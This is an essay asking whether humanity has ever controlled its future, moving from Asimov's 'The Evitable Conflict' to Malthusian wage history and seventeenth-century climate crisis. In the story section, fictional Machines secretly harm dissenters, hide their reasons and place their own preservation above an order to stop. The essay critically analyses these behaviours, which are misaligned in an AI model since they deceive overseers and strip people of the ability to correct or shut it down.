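# Has humanity ever controlled its own future, and would rule by benevolent machines change that?

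## Asimov's story and what it means to control a future

Philosophers of history have long asked whether humanity controls its own future, and artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical. People who warn that humanity could lose control to AI usually assume that it has some control to lose. Sceptics reply that population growth, weather, markets and war have always decided how societies fared, whatever their members wanted. These are impersonal forces, meaning pressures that shape outcomes without anyone intending the result. If the sceptics are right, one might also think that a world run by capable, well-meaning machines would take nothing from humanity and might serve it better than chance did.

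The historical claim can be tested against evidence such as records of wages before industry, the bad climate of the seventeenth century, military rivalry, and the rare deliberate attempts to steer a worldwide problem. Judging the claim about machines takes both political philosophy and the record of governments that tried to plan an economy by computer. Isaac Asimov put both claims into one short exchange at the end of "The Evitable Conflict", a story published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 and the last in the collection *I, Robot*. Writers on AI still refer to the story. Deseret News (2026), for example, opened a piece on Asimov and robots by retelling its plot.

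### The Machines and their errors

The story takes place in 2052. Earth is divided into four Regions (Eastern, Tropic, European and Northern), each with a Machine that works out what the regional economy should produce, where, and with how many workers. Together, the Machines manage production and distribution for the whole society. Unemployment, famine and war have disappeared. People follow the Machines' directions voluntarily because they believe it is the wisest course.

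Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 long tons too much. The Mexican Canal runs two months late, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain fall short, and a food plant at Tientsin in China lays off workers. None of this does serious harm. Waste in the Eastern Region is still below 0.1 per cent of turnover, although it was nearer 0.001 per cent in the Machine's first years. But Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, is troubled because there should be no errors at all. He sends for Susan Calvin, an elderly "robopsychologist" who has spent her life interpreting how robots behave.

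Byerley has already investigated the obvious explanations. One is a fault in the circuits, but Vincent Silver, research director at the company that builds robots, says the Machines correct themselves. He adds that no human could check them anyway. Mathematicians designed one artificial brain, used it to calculate a more complicated one, and arrived at the Machines after ten such steps. Another possible explanation is bad data, but Hiram Mackenzie, who administers the Northern Region, says a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with the rest of its data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Byerley even asked a Machine about the steel case, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation."

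The remaining explanation is disobedience. Byerley finds that members of the Society for Humanity were present at one failure after another. The Society is a small association of powerful people who resent taking directions from a computer. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions to discredit the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society and require an oath from anyone who wants an executive or technical post, and he accepts that this will restrict some civil liberties.

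Calvin tells him that disobedience cannot cause the errors, because the Machines correct for it. Each time an executive disobeys, the Machine gains data on how far and in which direction that person tends to deviate. It can then adjust its next instruction just enough that the disobedient response produces the best outcome. Calvin concludes that the Machines must intend the errors, and she looks at who has lost by them. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, went out of business when a more efficient competitor opened in the same city and the Machine gave him no warning. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, gave up his post after a cave-in, insisting that the Machine's answer had been different the first time he asked. The company that ran Almaden is selling out, and the directors of World Steel are losing control of the industry. All of them have ties to the Society, and they end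 up only a little worse off but much less influential.

Calvin attributes the pattern to a change in the First Law of Robotics. Asimov formulated the laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940. As Roger Clarke sets them out, the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. Calvin thinks that the Machines, which work for everybody at once, in effect read "humanity" where the law has "a human being". This lets them ruin a factory owner, which the original law forbids, if the harm is small and the benefit general. It also reorders the other laws, which tell a robot to obey people and to protect itself, but only where the First Law allows. The Machines judge that their own destruction would do humanity more damage than anything else, so self-preservation becomes part of the First Law and takes priority over an order to stop.

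Calvin says her theory is a guess based on a lifetime's experience. When Byerley protests, she cites the Machine's refusal to explain, which she attributes to the truth being likely to hurt people's pride and make them unhappy. A reader may object that the theory fits any behaviour, because it treats good results as evidence of benevolence, bad results as benevolence too subtle to share, and silence as consistent with both. Apart from Silver's word, nothing in the plot rules out the more ordinary possibility that the Machines have begun to fail.

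### Calvin's argument in steps

Byerley sees what follows if she is right. The Society for Humanity was correct, and mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never really had one. Economic and social forces that people failed to understand had always decided matters for them, she says, and so had climate and war. Her reply, with the reasoning that leads up to it, comes to this:

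1. Humanity has never had a say in its future, because it was always subject to forces it did not understand.
2. The Machines understand those forces.
3. The Machines control the economy, so nobody can stop them from acting on what they understand.
4. The Machines aim at the good of humanity.
5. Humanity therefore loses nothing under the Machines, and it gains peace.

Earlier in the evening, Byerley had described history since the sixteenth century as a series of conflicts that looked inevitable, that force failed to settle, and that lapsed when conditions changed. From the sixteenth century to the eighteenth, he says, Europe fought over whether the Habsburgs or the French royal house should dominate it, believing it could not be divided between them. It stayed divided until the upheaval that began in France in 1789 brought down both. Catholics and Protestants fought in the same belief, and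 Europe remains divided between them without anyone caring much. The empires of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries fought over the rest of the world until nationalism there ended their control. Then came wars of ideology, with atomic weapons, but robots and space travel arrived in time to make the quarrel between Adam Smith and Karl Marx seem unimportant. The story's title, "The Evitable Conflict", refers to Calvin's claim that under the Machines all conflicts become "evitable" and only the Machines are inevitable.

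This history is hasty, and Calvin herself remarks that the observations are not very profound. War's failure to decide a question shows that war is a poor way of deciding questions, not that every other way would have failed. People also brought about the changes that ended the old quarrels. They made the French Revolution and built the factories, even if none of them did so to end a dynastic rivalry.

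Calvin herself points out another weakness in the claim that the Machines aim at humanity's good, which is that no human being knows what that good is. She says technical civilisation may have caused more misery than it removed, in which case the Machines ought to lead people back to farming or herding, preferably without telling them. Or the answer may be a caste society, or complete anarchy. "Only the Machines know," she says. An EBSCO reference entry covering the *I, Robot* stories also identifies the ambiguity of what counts as harm or good for humans as the story's theme. A benevolent ruler, as the term is used here, aims at the good of the people governed, whether or not they agreed to be governed or can object. If those people cannot say what their good is, and the ruler will not tell them, then a population being moved into a caste system cannot tell whether its ruler is benevolent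 or malfunctioning.

### A question of history and a question of value

Calvin's reply mixes a historical question, whether humanity ever controlled its future, with a question of value, whether good management is better than self-direction. Self-direction here means that a society's members decide its course, well or badly. The two questions need separate answers, because knowing whether humanity controlled its future in the past doesn't settle what to think of the Machines.

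Even if Calvin is right that humanity has never controlled its own future, the Machines take away its chance to learn how. A guardian who kindly arranged for a child never to run her own life would deprive her of the same chance, even though she had never run it before. The Machines act against anyone who tries to do without them, assessing their opponents in advance and moving them to posts where they can do no harm. Impersonal forces such as drought don't act against people who try to overcome them, so people who dig enough wells may learn to live with droughts.

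Even if Susan Calvin is wrong that humanity never had a say in its future, people might still do well to give up control. If they steered themselves into a series of ideological wars with atomic weapons, they have some reason to consider other arrangements, and philosophers since John Stuart Mill have argued over whether a good despot would be an acceptable one. Calvin's claim therefore matters less than its place in the dialogue suggests. It supports only the conclusion that humanity loses nothing, and only in the narrow sense that people can't lose control they don't have.

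In the passage that introduces the story, Calvin tells the narrator that she believes Byerley was a robot. If she is right, she is the only human in the room when the two of them discuss humanity's future, and she is content to see humanity managed.

### How critics have read it

Zachary Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, takes the ending more or less at face value. He finds in it the start of Asimov's case for centralised order, "even against humanity's own inclinations", and reads the story in the context of the years just after the United Nations was founded in 1945, when a world government seemed less remote than it later did. This fits a 1987 editorial in which Asimov wrote that someone was going to govern him, either a distant bureaucrat or the neighbourhood bully, and that he would vote for the bureaucrat. But Reger also shows where the reasoning leads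 in the later fiction. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), the same premise by which Vrasayana lost his iodine plant leads two robots to let a plot to irradiate the Earth go ahead, because they judge that humanity will gain from having to leave and settle the galaxy.

Some readings simplify the story. Reger says Calvin uncovers a plot, but in the text she offers a guess. COVE's *Isaac Asimov, "The Evitable Conflict"*, a short entry in an online edition, describes the Machines as superintelligent. Byerley, however, says they are not superbrains in the popular sense, and Calvin finds them too specialised to have a personality. They are better than humans at collecting and analysing data, and their influence comes from everyone acting on their results. COVE does capture the ambivalence of the ending well. The story expresses real anxiety about losing control but also suggests that humanity has never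 had it, and leaves the tension between the two unresolved.

Charles Elkins, in *Isaac Asimov's FOUNDATION Novels*, makes the charge of historical determinism against Asimov's other famous series. He examines "psychohistory", the fictional science that the scholar Hari Seldon uses to predict how whole populations will behave over centuries. Elkins traces the idea to a crude, mechanical Marxism, common in the 1930s, which held that history obeys laws as strict as those of physics. Marx and Engels themselves, he points out, were careful to describe their laws as tendencies. Elkins sees a pervasive fatalism in the novels, because every struggle by the characters confirms Seldon's Plan. Only a small elite that understands the Plan is free, and it must keep the masses ignorant, because the predictions fail if people learn of them.

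Elkins does not discuss "The Evitable Conflict", but much of the structure carries over. Resisting the Machines is futile because they have already allowed for it, and they too keep their reasons secret. If the course of history were fixed, the Machines could not steer it, just as Seldon's guardians would have nothing to guard. Although her phrasing obscures it, Calvin's complaint about the human past is therefore a complaint about ignorance. Economic and social forces determined what happened because nobody understood them, and whoever does understand them can direct them. People sometimes overcome ignorance, so on her own account the most she could show is that humanity had not yet had a say in its future.

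The Polish novelist and critic Stanisław Lem thought better of the story than Elkins did of the novels. In *Fantastyka i futurologia*, his long study of science fiction, Lem praised its central theme as valuable both for thinking about the future and on empirical grounds, though this doesn't mean he accepted what Calvin concludes from it. The subject was close to his own interests. Dagmar Barnouw (1979), in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, counts him among the most effective commentators on the troubles of complex and vulnerable social systems in an age of technology.

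### Control and influence

Calvin never says what it would mean for humanity to have a say in its future. One workable definition is that people control their future when they collectively understand what shapes it and choose an aim, the outcome follows from that choice, and they can change course later.

Each part excludes something that could be mistaken for control. A village that holds a ceremony for rain and then gets rain wanted that outcome but did not cause it. A government that prints money to pay its debts, and is surprised by the inflation, had a large effect without understanding it. People who follow a custom because no one has thought of an alternative have not chosen it. A decision that binds all later generations, even if it is well informed, leaves them without control because they cannot reverse it.

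Influence is weaker than control. A person or group has influence if they can affect what happens but can't determine the outcome, like one buyer in a market or one state in an arms race. Humans have always had a great deal of influence. They have cleared forests, moved species between continents and fought wars that redrew borders. The dispute with Calvin is over whether they have ever had control.

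By this test, people in Calvin's own world do not control their future. They chose to adopt the Machines, but they do not understand them, as Silver admits. Outcomes follow the Machines' choices, and people cannot change course, since Calvin warns Byerley that even a campaign against the Society, meant to defend the Machines, would repeatedly run into trouble. Lincoln Ngoma, who runs the Tropic Region, calls the Machine a labour-saving device and is confident that his people could manage without it. If Calvin is right, Ngoma is mistaken and could not learn this from his daily experience. As far as she describes them, the Machines pass all four parts of the test, so in 2052 they are the ones who control humanity's future, and perhaps the first to do so.

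*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar but looser definition. They say the literature on losing control to AI seldom explains what control is, and define it as the ability to set and get goals. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and the party in control must achieve them reliably. This takes four things. The party must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity for the conditions it may face, as a heating system needs enough power for a blizzard and not just for a mild day. Finally, its parts must not work against each other.

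Much of this matches the four-part test. Setting goals corresponds to choice, achieving them to effect, and resetting them to the ability to change course. Understanding is part of the loop because Chin and colleagues hold that nobody can choose good interventions without a sound model of what they are intervening in. They also say that control has degrees and is always relative to someone and to some level of goal. For example, a ministry may control a canal even if nobody controls the economy it serves.

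The differences show up at the scale of humanity. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as a collective capacity "to set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits". They think people could lose it through many small delegations, each sensible on its own, which other writers call gradual disempowerment. They are much more cheerful about the past than Calvin is. They write that humanity has largely been "in the driver's seat", although for long stretches people believed that their goals came from God.

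Their evidence may not support so strong a claim. They grant that humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people. They also allow an observer to infer a goal from behaviour when nobody has stated one. Together, these concessions set a low bar for control, because almost any lasting arrangement can look like a goal that somebody achieved. Their examples include the Jewish ban on pork and the Hindu ban on beef, which they explain by the difficulty of rearing pigs in the Near East and the greater value of Indian cattle as a source of work and milk. Those rules may well have served the people who kept them, but they could also have spread because communities that kept them did better, without anyone choosing them for that reason. The United Nations' development goals, which they also cite, do involve a collective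 choice, but control requires more than choice. A better example, which they mention only in a footnote, is the international ban on the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer.

### Order that nobody designed

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave a classic statement of the idea that useful institutions can arise without anyone intending them. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that nations "stumble upon establishments" that result from human action but not from human design. The first person to claim a field and intend it for his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law, nor did the first person to follow a leader see that he was setting a precedent for permanent subordination. The legal system and the state grew out of people's solutions to immediate problems as they accumulated.

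Ferguson argues that planning rarely prevails because anyone who makes schemes for other people "will find an opponent in every person who is disposed to scheme for himself". Their plans conflict, and the result matches none of them. Later generations credit Rome to Romulus and the Spartan constitution to Lycurgus, but Ferguson thinks these men at most took the lead among people who were already disposed to the same institutions. He says that people act "with equal blindness to the future" even in enlightened ages.

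This supports Calvin's view but also changes it. She speaks of forces as if they acted on humanity from outside, which is reasonable for climate, but Ferguson's forces consist entirely of human choices. A society can be full of intelligent, purposeful people who all have real influence and still end up somewhere none of them chose, because it has many planners and no way to combine their plans. This lack of control does not require determinism or stupidity. The Machines overcome the obstacle Ferguson describes in a way he did not consider, by calculating each opponent's resistance in advance and correcting for it.

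Ferguson's claim goes too far as a universal law. He wrote that "no constitution is formed by concert," and the sentence was still in the 1782 edition. Within a few years, thirteen American states had agreed on a written constitution, which came into effect in 1789. A defender of Ferguson can answer that its framers worked with institutions they had inherited, and that the country did not turn out as they expected. Both points are fair, but they change the question from whether people ever design institutions to whether the results follow the design.

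The engineer Edward Lee has applied much the same reasoning to technology. In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021) he rejects "digital creationism", his term for the belief that technology comes from deliberate top-down design. He thinks software engineers resemble agents of mutation in an evolutionary process. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who observed that Breton fishermen copied their boats from other boats. Bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so one could say that the sea designed the boats. Similarly, users and their culture shape a product such as Facebook at least as much as its programmers do, and the product changes its users. Lee's answer to the question in his title is no: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." A later chapter, *Are We In Control?* (2024), is more moderate and gives evolution a major role in technology alongside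 deliberate decisions.

### How much to ask

Lee reaches Calvin's conclusion partly by using a demanding standard for control. He calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd", and he compares steering technology to driving a car while the road map rearranges itself. If control requires everyone to act together under conditions that don't change, nobody has ever had it. But he also says that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. Nudging counts as control if people can reliably set a new direction and correct it later, but only as influence if the results aren't dependable. Lee does not say which he means, and this ambiguity may explain his disagreement with Chin and colleagues.

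Chin and colleagues illustrate the two ends of the scale with simple cases. If control includes achieving the impossible, such as travelling faster than light or winning a fair lottery on demand, nobody controls anything. At the other end, a person who wants the sun to rise each day will get what he wants, but it would be silly to say that he controls the sunrise. A standard for history can fail in the same two ways. If control requires complete foresight and unanimous consent, humanity has never controlled its future, whatever the historical record shows. If any human contribution to the outcome counts as control, humanity has always had it, even in Calvin's world, where the executive who disobeys the Machine also contributes to the result the Machine was aiming for.

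The standard for controlling a future has to be the same for people and Machines, and Calvin's argument is weak on this point. She says humanity had no say because it did not understand the forces acting on it, but the Machines do not understand everything either. Mackenzie mentions cotton buyers who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. They cannot explain how they judge, so they have no data to give the Machine, and he says there are innumerable cases like this. If partial understanding is enough for the Machines, it should also be enough for people who understood a particular danger well enough to do something about it.

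"Never" is also a very strong word. Calvin's sentence is false as she spoke it if people even once understood a force, chose an aim, got the result they chose and kept the power to revise it. But showing that humanity has largely controlled its own future would take many such occasions, including some against the economy, the climate and war, the forces that Calvin lists.

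## The economy before industry: population growth and wages

Economic forces come first in Calvin's account of what decided humanity's future for it. England from about 1250 to 1800 is a good test of this because historians have wage records for nearly every decade. Around 1300, many English people were very poor. Mark Bailey, in *The regulation of the rural market in waged labour in fourteenth-century England*, cites an estimate that a third of the population lived below the poverty line. An unskilled labourer needed at least 180 days of paid work a year to buy the bare necessities for a family of four, and many could not find that much. By 1800, English farmers and craftsmen had much better techniques, but wages had not kept pace. Thomas Malthus, a clergyman and economist, offered an explanation in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798).

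### Why better techniques did not make people richer

Suppose farmers discover a better way to rotate their crops. Each worker produces more, so wages rise. People with higher wages can afford to marry earlier and feed their children better, so births rise and deaths fall. As the population grows on a fixed amount of land, people farm poorer soil and work each field harder, and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Wages then fall until births no longer exceed deaths.

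The simplest version of the model has one equation for the wage:

w = A × N^(−a)

Here w is the real wage, meaning what a day's pay will buy, A is the level of technology and N is the population. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, measures how steeply the wage falls as more people crowd onto the same land. The model also assumes that population grows when the wage is above a certain level, w*, and shrinks when it is below, so population is stable only at w*.

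If a = 0.5, the wage equals technology divided by the square root of the population. In the table, the population is stable at 100 and w* is 10 before technology doubles.

| Stage | Technology (A) | Population (N) | Wage (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Technology doubles | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| Population has doubled | 200 | 200 | 14.1 |
| Population has quadrupled | 200 | 400 | 10 |

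The wage doubles at first, but more than half of the gain is gone by the time the population has doubled. The population stops growing when it reaches four times its original size, and by then the wage is back at w*. In general, the population settles at (A/w*)^(1/a), so better technology permanently raises the population but not the wage.

The long-run wage depends on whatever affects births and deaths, such as marriage customs, hygiene and violence. If a king cleaned up the water supply or ended a civil war, more people would survive at any given wage. The population would then grow until the wage settled at a lower level than before. His subjects would live longer, but they would also be poorer, which he did not intend.

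Nobody in this economy chooses w*. Each couple decides how many children to have, and one more child makes no noticeable difference to wages across the country. But when millions of couples each have one more, wages fall for all their children. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice leads to a result that they all like less than one they could have reached together. It also fits Ferguson's view of history, in which people's plans fail because of other people's plans. A ruler cannot solve the problem by ordering employers to pay more, because the order does not change the amount of land or the number of people who need to live from it.

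### Crowded but not rich

If Malthus was right, technically advanced societies before industry should have had more people than others but not higher incomes. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this by comparing the territories of modern countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Since larger populations may invent more, they needed a measure of technology that population could not have caused. They used the number of years since the people of each territory had taken up farming, because early farmers had a head start in developing writing, metalwork and transport. As a further check, they predicted when farming began from the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in the region.

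Across 147 countries in 1500, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with a population density 1.09 per cent higher, and land that was 1 per cent more productive went with a density 0.58 per cent higher. The check using wild species, which was possible for 96 countries, gave a larger effect of farming history, at 2.08 per cent. Income figures for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. In those countries, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income per person, and Ashraf and Galor could not distinguish the income effect from zero. (They write technology into their equation differently, so doubling it doubles the population instead of quadrupling it. Income still returns to its old level.)

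The evidence on density is much stronger than the evidence on income. With only 31 countries in the income sample, the true effect could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 0.4 per cent, and the sample was too small to repeat the check with wild species. The income figures come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who said he had not filled gaps by assuming that Malthus was right, which would have made the test circular. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with better data or more people, they found a small positive effect on income in the year 1000, but it was significant only at the loosest conventional level. Technology may therefore have made people slightly richer before 1500, but it had a much larger effect on population.

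### Wages after the Black Death

The plague that reached England in 1348 was close to an experiment on the Malthusian model, because it killed people but left the land unchanged. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) finds that plagues heavily influenced English wages over the following centuries by changing the population. It estimates that the Black Death reduced the population by 32 per cent. Repeated outbreaks followed, and by 1450 England had about half as many people as in 1300.

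*The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) reports that English real wages fell by about 20 per cent in the first two years, as crops went unharvested, building stopped and prices shot up. Wages then rose for decades. According to Bouscasse and colleagues, an unskilled building worker's daily wage bought 161 per cent more in the 1440s than in the 1270s. One set of estimates has yearly income rising by only about 70 per cent, because people worked fewer days. Historians dispute those estimates, but if they are right, English workers took a good part of their gain as free time. The population later recovered and wages fell again, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels.

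English employers resisted the rise in wages. The government issued an Ordinance of Labourers in 1349, and Parliament followed it in 1351 with a Statute that capped pay at pre-plague levels, restricted workers' movement and compelled the able-bodied to work. Bailey studied 1,445 court sessions on six manors and concluded that manorial authorities had hardly regulated hired labour before the plague, so the laws were a new kind of intervention. Jedwab and colleagues say that the limits held down money wages in the 1350s but became less effective later, and that such restrictions proved almost impossible to enforce in the long run.

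The labour laws lasted much longer than their effect on wages. Bailey cites the historian Judith Bennett, who traces their basic principles forward to the start of the nineteenth century and into the employment law of the British Empire. By one estimate, that law affected about a quarter of the world's people. The men who passed the Statute greatly influenced the future, but they did not get the low wages they wanted.

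The fall in population did not raise wages everywhere. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87 per cent between 1348 and 1350. In Spain, wages fell until the end of the century, although a smaller share of the population had died. Spain already had too few workers for its land, so losing more of them disrupted production without relieving any crowding. Bailey notes that some European lords responded to the shortage of labour by strengthening serfdom, while others had to bargain it away. Whether workers could earn more after a fall in population therefore depended partly on the power of their lords.

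### Marrying late

Malthus thought that two kinds of check limit population: "positive checks", such as famine and disease, which raise the death rate, and "preventive checks", such as contraception and late marriage, which lower the birth rate. North-western Europe had a strong preventive check. In 1965 the demographer John Hajnal described what scholars now call the European marriage pattern, in which women commonly married in their mid-twenties and a sizeable minority never married. In much of the rest of the world, nearly all women married, and at younger ages.

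Late marriage raises w*, because couples have fewer children at any given wage. If it raised w* from 10 to 12.5 in the example above, the population would settle at 256 instead of 400, and everyone would be permanently better off. Two societies with the same land and tools could therefore have different standard of living because their members married at different ages. This is a serious objection to treating population growth as a force outside human influence.

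It is harder to argue that late marriage gave people control over wages. Couples generally waited until they could support a household, and many young people first spent years as live-in servants. They wanted households of their own, and higher wages across England were a side effect. Some economic historians whom Bailey cites, including Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, argue that the custom itself arose partly from the plague, because the shortage of labour drew many more women into paid work around the North Sea.

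### A slow force and an unplanned escape

The near return to the position of 1300 suggests that English technology had barely improved in three centuries. To measure the improvement, Bouscasse and colleagues first compare wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because of the Statute, and estimate that the exponent a was 0.70. With that value, doubling technology would multiply the population by about 2.7 instead of four. They then attribute to productivity any lasting change in wages that population does not explain. They find no productivity growth before 1600, growth of about 2 per cent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 per cent per decade from 1810 to 1860.

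The date when England's productivity began to grow is uncertain. In the simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the probability that growth began before the English Civil War broke out in 1642 is only 60 per cent. "Productivity" here includes the effects of institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation as well as technology. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark implied that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to an error in Clark's 2010 figures, which he later corrected, and the rest to differences in data and method.

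If their date is right, growth started well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown and which some economists credit with making England rich. They also find no sharp acceleration after it. The possible causes they suggest include Henry VIII's confiscation of monastic land, the spread of printing and the expansion of overseas trade. People did these things deliberately, but not to start two centuries of economic growth.

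Bouscasse and colleagues also find that population responded only weakly to wages. When real income doubled, population growth rose by just 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. In the version of their model that assumes a constant working year, the estimate is consistent with no response at all. After a plague, the population would have taken 116 to 354 years to recover half its losses, depending on the version. Two earlier studies estimated 107 and 431 years.

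If the pull towards w* takes centuries, a society with modest but steady technical progress can keep wages above w* for a long time. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3 per cent per decade would eventually double the wage, even with the population still responding as Malthus described. They think this could explain long periods of prosperity such as Song China and the Dutch golden age. Malthus's mechanism therefore did not keep everyone before industry at bare subsistence.

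In another respect the slowness supports Calvin's argument, because people can hardly guide their actions by a process that takes longer than a lifetime to become visible. A labourer in 1550 might have known that his grandfather ate better, but he had little chance of working out why. Disease, which Calvin does not mention, was the main cause of the large swings in English wages before 1600, and people had less control over it than over anything in a market. People in the fourteenth century did not know what caused the plague, let alone how to stop it. Cold and failed harvests were also beyond their control.

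Even after productivity began to grow, population growth absorbed much of the benefit. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800. They rose sharply after 1800, even though the population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860, which would have been very difficult in the old economy. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the change to coal. Draught animals, human workers and firewood all need land, whereas a steam engine can run on fuel from underground. England and Wales used more than ten times as much energy in 1850 as in 1700, and nearly all of the increase came from coal. As land became less important to production, each additional worker lowered wages less. People built and bought steam engines to pump out mines and drive machinery, and unintentionally freed the country from the Malthusian limit.

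### Did earlier peoples choose their societies?

By 1250 the English had inherited kings, lords and a dependence on grain. The anthropologist David Graeber and archaeologist David Wengrow argue in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021) that earlier peoples had far more freedom to decide how to live. On their account, foragers moved with the seasons between small bands and larger, more hierarchical gatherings, so they knew from experience that they could arrange society differently. People experimented with farming for thousands of years without committing to it. Around 3300 BCE the inhabitants of Britain gave up growing cereals and went back to gathering hazelnuts, but kept their pigs and cattle.

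Two of Graeber and Wengrow's examples come closest to control over a whole society. Teotihuacan, a Mexican city of about 100,000 people, stopped building pyramids around 300 CE or somewhat earlier. Someone desecrated its finest temple, and the city then housed much of its population in well-built stone apartment compounds. At Cahokia, in what is now Illinois, rulers presided over mass killings and a steep social hierarchy from the eleventh century until people abandoned the site in the fourteenth. Graeber and Wengrow believe that a backlash against Cahokia led later North Americans to design constitutions to keep overlords from returning.

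In *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022), the historian Walter Scheidel praises the book for recovering neglected millennia but accuses it of exaggerating the power of ideas and neglecting population, geography and war. He says that nobody can know whether humans spent most of the last 40,000 years alternating between social forms. He also thinks that the freedom to walk away depended on mobile habits and plenty of empty land, both of which farming populations lost as they grew. This took thousands of years, but he argues that "Even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap." He notes that around the beginning of the Common Era, up to three quarters of all people lived in four Eurasian empires.

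Scheidel doubts that North America was an exception. It had few people and no horses, so subjects could leave and would-be rulers could not easily pursue them. Roughly 7,000 years passed between the first crops and the first states in Central America and the Andes, so the absence of lasting states further north by 1500 is unsurprising. He objects most strongly to Graeber and Wengrow's remark that where to set the dial between freedom and determinism is "largely a matter of taste", because he considers it a very difficult question of evidence.

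He is right about that, and his point about empty land fits the Malthusian model well, since population growth fills the land. But a long-term trend towards states doesn't rule out that some communities chose their own arrangements. Scheidel himself thinks it more likely than not that Teotihuacan had no king in its later period. The larger difficulty is that neither Teotihuacan nor Cahokia left written records. Archaeologists can tell that the people of Teotihuacan stopped building pyramids, but not whether they debated the matter and decided on a new order or one elite replaced another.

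More recently, archaeologists have measured how much early societies varied by comparing the sizes of 50,000 houses, as a measure of wealth, in more than 1,000 settlements over 10,000 years (Live Science, *Inequality isn't new but it's far from inevitable*). Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) stress the general tendency described in the title of their paper, *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*. Feinman and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, stress the exceptions, and find that inequality did not follow "immediately or mechanically" from population pressure. The two findings are compatible, and together they count against strict determinism. The news report refers to political choices, which implies that the more equal societies became so by choice. The findings don't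 establish this, because societies can differ for reasons that none of their members intended.

### What the English could control

In its control of wages and population, England before 1800 fails most of the four-part test. People did not understand the mechanism before Malthus described it in 1798, when coal was already beginning to weaken it. They made choices, but almost always for a household or an estate. The clearest attempt to choose an outcome for the whole country was the Statute of Labourers, which was meant to keep most of the population poor. It had its intended effect for only about a decade. Parliament could amend or repeal its laws, but it had no acceptable way to reverse a century of population growth.

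English people did better on a smaller scale. In 1348 the Oxfordshire village of Newington had a by-law against harbouring any gleaner who could earn a penny a day and food by reaping. Gleaning, which meant gathering leftover grain after the harvest, was lighter work, and Bailey explains that the rule reserved it for children, the elderly and the infirm. The villagers understood the problem and had a clear aim, and each summer they could see whether the rule worked and change it if it did not. If people obeyed the rule, Newington met all four parts of the test for control over who gleaned its fields. It had no such control over what a reaper's penny would buy, which depended on harvests and on how many people were looking for work across England.

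## Climate: the crisis of the seventeenth century

English harvests depended on the weather, which was unusually cold for much of the time between 1250 and 1800. Average temperatures began to fall in the Arctic midway through the thirteenth century and eventually fell around the world. Historians call this cold period the Little Ice Age, and many date its end to about 1850. *Crisis and Opportunity in a Changing Climate*, the introduction to historian Dagomar Degroot's *The Frigid Golden Age* (2018), places the coldest stretch between about 1560 and 1720, when the world was roughly 1°C colder than it was between 1900 and 1960. Volcanic eruptions contributed to the cold by filling the upper air with particles that blocked sunlight. The sun was also slightly dimmer from about 1645 to 1715, when it had very few sunspots.

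### How one degree could cause a famine

A small change in average temperature can greatly change the extremes. The world has warmed by just over 1°C since the Little Ice Age ended, and Degroot notes that severe heat waves are now four times as common as in 1850. In the seventeenth century, the damaging extremes were late frosts and cold, wet summers, which shortened the growing season. On high or northern land, the grain might not ripen at all.

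Farmers also had to save part of each harvest as seed. Suppose a farmer harvests four grains for every one he sows and keeps one to sow again, which leaves three to eat. If the harvest falls by 30 per cent, he gets 2.8 grains and can eat 1.8, so he has lost 40 per cent of his food. Prices rise even more steeply, because people can't put off eating, so they bid against each other for what is left. In many parts of early modern Europe, a 30 per cent fall in the harvest could double the price of bread, and a 50 per cent fall quintupled it. A labourer who normally spent half his wages on bread would need all of them in the first case and two and a half times his wages in the second.

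Hungry people fall ill more easily, and they carry diseases when they leave home to look for food. Those who stay may riot or refuse to pay taxes. A government short of money may then demand more from its subjects or lose control of its unpaid soldiers.

### Parker's global crisis

The British historian Geoffrey Parker argued in *Global Crisis* (2013) that this sequence helped bring down governments across much of the world. Historians had discussed a "general crisis" of the seventeenth century since the 1950s. Eric Hobsbawm attributed it to the transition from feudalism to capitalism, and Hugh Trevor-Roper to a struggle between royal courts and the provinces. Both theories were about Europe, and neither could easily explain why China collapsed in the same decade as the Spanish and British monarchies.

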